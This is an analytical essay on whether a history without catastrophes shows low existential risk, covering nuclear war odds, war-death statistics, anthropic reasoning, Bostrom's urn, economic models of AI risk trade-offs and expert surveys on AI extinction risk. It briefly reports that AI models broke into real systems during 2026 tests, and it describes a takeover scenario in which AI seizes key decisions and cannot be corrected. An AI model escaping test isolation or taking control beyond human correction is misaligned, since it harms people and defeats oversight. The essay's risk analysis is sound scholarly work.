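People can correct many harms after they appear, but nobody would be left to correct human extinction. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a term that also covers a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. New technology has not caused an existential catastrophe so far, and optimists can count that as part of its good record. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the record is compared with the average time we would expect to pass before such a catastrophe.

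Averages are little help in judging the risk of rare catastrophes. A fall in child mortality reflects well over 100 million births a year, so chance can hardly explain it. But a disaster that occurs once in several centuries does not affect the average until it happens. Income could easily have grown for 200 years despite a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe each year, since the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 82 per cent.

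### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same every year, *p*, the chance of 80 years without one would be (1 − *p*)^80. That chance falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3.7 per cent, so the record rules out only yearly risks above that level at 95 per cent confidence.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
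|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, the world would have had almost an even chance of getting through those 80 years, but would probably not get through the next 100. The record favours lower risks, but only weakly. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of about 67 per cent.

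Near misses provide some further evidence. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Such cases suggest that the risk was not negligible, but they also show that people sometimes stop a disaster at the last moment, so we can't use them to estimate the risk precisely.

A much longer record can be reassuring. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, which by the same method rules out a yearly risk of extinction from natural causes above about 1 in 67,000. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall lowered the limit to about 1 in 870,000 by using the longer survival of the whole human genus. But people had no nuclear weapons for almost all of that time, and they have not yet lived with advanced AI.

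### War deaths and the long peace

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, and that the absence of war between great powers since the 1950s is part of the decline. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb tested the claim about war on 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths.

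By one estimate, wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If such wars strike at random, there is a 52 per cent chance of going 60 years without one. Pinker prefers to count deaths relative to world population, which makes older wars count as larger and shortens the average wait to 35 years. The chance of going 60 years without such a war would then still be about 18 per cent.

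The wide range in the sizes of wars makes the problem worse. On Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, about 63 per cent of the wars that exceed a very large death toll also exceed twice that toll. By comparison, many adults are over 170 centimetres tall, but none are over 340. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and a period that happens not to include one looks much safer than it was. Scaled to today's population, the larger wars in the data killed an average of 17.7 million people each. After allowing for wars that could have happened but didn't, Cirillo and Taleb estimate the true average at 36.9 million.

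Many of the death tolls are rough guesses, especially for ancient wars. The result held up when Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts or chose different estimates for the same war. Pooling 2,000 years of wars is more questionable, because trade, democracy or nuclear weapons may have changed the causes of war since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb accept that their data are not evidence against such a change. In 2018, Aaron Clauset analyzed wars between states since 1823 and concluded that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could distinguish it from luck.

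A few decades of relative peace provide a little statistical evidence about the risk of war, as the nuclear figures show. Cirillo goes too far in his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, when he writes that such a period means "nothing statistically".

Pinker had answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in a 2012 essay, *Fooled by Belligerence*. He replied that his book was about past violence and did not promise that peace would last. The book discussed at length how a few huge wars dominate the statistics, and said that another was possible. His case also covered homicide, slavery and judicial torture, and it relied both on counts of wars and on evidence about causes, such as the end of conquest as a normal aim of governments.

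This is a good defence of the book. Homicide figures count many separate deaths, so a long fall in them is hard to attribute to luck. But the defence involves giving up the inference from a quiet period to a low risk of an enormous disaster, which an optimist about AI would need. That inference requires showing that the causes of disaster have weakened.

### Do survivors see a misleading record?

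Even the weak reassurance from a past without catastrophes may be too strong, because only survivors can look back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from being around to count them. People alive today would find no human extinction in their past, however high the risk had been.

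Suppose a supervolcano erupts in 20 per cent of generations, and each eruption has an even chance of ending all life. Histories with many eruptions tend to end early, so survivors will, on average, find eruptions in only 11 per cent of past generations. It seems they should adjust that figure upwards to estimate the true rate.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts this effect but argues that another cancels it. If eruptions really happened in 20 per cent of generations, only about one planet in 38,000 would still have life after 100 generations. Surviving that long is therefore strong evidence that the rate is lower.

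The cancellation is exact in Thomas's model. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each generation and *q* the chance of surviving one. The probability of finding *k* eruptions in *n* generations, with life surviving them all, is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*

The last factor is the same for every value of *p*, so it doesn't affect how the values compare. The rest is the ordinary formula for coin tosses, which is largest when *p* equals the observed frequency, *k*/*n*. If survivors find 11 eruptions in 100 generations, the evidence favours a rate of 11 per cent over one of 20 per cent by about 18 to 1.

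Whether people may treat their own survival as evidence is disputed. Thomas imagines a Martian who learns of the same eruptions but would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can clearly use the formula. Thomas argues that people on Earth should reach the same conclusion, because it should depend on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

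Thomas's argument is more convincing, though it depends on general questions about self-locating evidence that philosophers have not settled. It doesn't help optimists much. If Thomas is right, 80 years without a nuclear war need no discount for the supposed bias, but they still rule out only yearly risks above 3.7 per cent. The bias would in any case be small for a nuclear war that left many survivors to record it.

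### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, and they cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom thinks this is partly luck. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that few governments have managed it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known before doing the research that a bomb would be difficult to make.

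Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event from a count of past cases. By this rule, after 1,000 draws without a black ball, the chance that the next is black is 1 in 1,002, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50 per cent. So even if each new invention is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the total risk becomes large if people keep inventing.

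These figures wrongly treat all inventions as draws of the same kind. The zip and the bicycle could never have ended civilisation, so counting them makes the record look better than it is. If we count only inventions that could kill a large part of humanity, there may be just two, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The rule then gives a one in four chance that the next such invention is a black ball, but with so few cases, that figure depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption. The record for those two is also unsettled, since either could still cause a catastrophe.

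Inventing also differs from drawing at random because people choose what to look for, can sometimes see a danger in advance, and can develop a defence before the technology it guards against. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation if the world kept its present weak means of policing individuals and restraining states. Much stronger policing and global government might prevent that, but he acknowledges that they could also make a worldwide tyranny possible. Optimists have a stronger argument in people's ability to choose and control their inventions than in the lack of a catastrophe so far.

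### How much risk higher incomes could justify

Even someone who knew the risk from advanced AI would have to decide whether the benefits were worth it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Jones, studies that choice with a simple model. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

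In the United States, people's choices about risk suggest that a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

with both the value of life and the growth measured in years of consumption. At first the cost is 1 per cent of 6, or 6 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. If the risk were 2 per cent, the cost would be 12 per cent and people should stop at once.

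As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when that value reaches ten times their consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (the logarithmic case), people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

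Jones then considers a single gamble in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
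| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite income is worth so little in the second row because well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, life today already provides six of a possible seven units of well-being. Unlimited wealth would add the seventh, but ordinary growth would provide roughly half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted. That leaves a net benefit of about half a unit out of seven, or 7.1 per cent.

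This ceiling does not apply to longer life. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years directly offset the risk of losing years. Königs's gamble, with its 20 per cent risk of extinction, would therefore fail in the second row if AI only sped up growth, but pass if it also halved the death rate.

The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would disagree, because extinction would also prevent everything later generations could have done. Jones acknowledges that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer, which could be better than accepting the gamble or refusing it for good.

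It is uncertain which row is right. Happiness surveys fit the logarithmic case fairly well over today's range of incomes, but that pattern can't continue without limit because the survey scale stops at 10. Economists' estimates from people's behaviour mostly suggest that extra income loses value faster than in the logarithmic case.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In their main example, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year, and extra income loses value at a rate between those in the first two rows of the table. Under these assumptions, they find people should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent.

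That number depends heavily on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner's published cut-offs match their formulas if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. A year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the same formula gives a cut-off of about 16 per cent, so the 0.28 per cent figure is a poor guide to policy.

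Another of Growiec and Prettner's results is more robust. Even in the logarithmic case, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 per cent. Spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of world income, so the case for spending more does not require a precise estimate of the risk, provided there are projects that would reduce it. However, the calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk.

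### Whether growth makes people safer

Jones treats a world without advanced AI as free of existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that existing technology is dangerous. If the world has to pass through a dangerous stage, getting through it faster can reduce the total risk. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is 9.5 per cent over 100 years and 4.9 per cent over 50. If technology stopped advancing during that stage and the yearly risk never fell, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor who used to work at OpenAI.

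Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that we can expect the dangerous stage to end because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they gain less from more consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done in rich countries. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra income loses value faster than in the logarithmic case. The same condition makes people in Jones's model unwilling to gamble much for higher incomes.

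The gain from speed is modest in the simulated example. The yearly extinction risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An extra extinction risk of just over 1 per cent from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

Advanced AI might well carry such a risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the simple argument for speed also applies only when all the technologies that affect the risk advance together. AI could speed up pathogen design more than vaccine production. And if the danger comes from introducing a technology, as with Bostrom's urn, introducing the same technologies sooner does not reduce the total risk, and doing so hastily may increase it. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that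 the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Going faster than that rate would again mean giving up some safety for more income.

A more serious objection is that rival companies and governments make decisions about safety separately. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, a reader quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's complaint that the draft treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people bears the full cost of its own caution but receives only about 4 per cent of the benefit. Wealth makes safety measures affordable without making rivals cooperate. The AI companies whose models broke into real systems during tests in 2026 could easily have paid for better isolation for those tests.

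Past growth could plausibly make the future safer by giving governments more wealth to spend on safety. That is a better reason for optimism than the absence of a catastrophe so far, but it depends on governments spending the money soon enough and on AI not adding more risk than the spending removes.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

The historical record cannot supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest of these surveys, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 23 per cent to an "extremely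 good" outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 9 per cent to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. The medians were 10 and 5 per cent.

Small changes in wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey.

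In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The 169 participants exchanged arguments for months and received rewards for persuading one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and the debate barely narrowed the gap.

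Forecasters who have predicted elections and wars well may not predict AI well. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median AI expert expected 2030, but it did so in 2025. A later analysis found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show which group's extinction estimates to trust.

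According to Growiec and Prettner, the average forecast in March 2026 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. Users have little reason to forecast extinction honestly, because nobody would collect points for correctly predicting it. Growiec and Prettner also quote estimates from well-known individuals, which vary far more, from below 0.01 per cent by LeCun to above 95 per cent by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

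One reason for the spread is that each estimate combines several guesses. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four:

- *p*₁, the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives in the period considered
- *p*₂, the chance that it then takes over the main decisions
- *p*₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start
- *p*₄, the chance that its goals are good at first but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them

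The total is

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the combined probability is 19 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent if all four are 30 per cent, and rises to 45 per cent if all four are 70 per cent. Few people could explain why they chose 50 per cent rather than 30 or 70 for any of them.

The surveys show that many people who know AI well take the risk of extinction seriously, and that the average researcher thinks a very good outcome is more likely than a very bad one. But they do not measure the risk itself, and they are too imprecise to settle whether it is worth taking. The median of 5 per cent in Grace and colleagues' survey is almost exactly the highest risk worth taking for 10 per cent growth in Jones's model, as shown in the second row of the table. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the same gamble would look clearly worthwhile,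 while at Yudkowsky's 95 per cent it would not be worth taking in any row.
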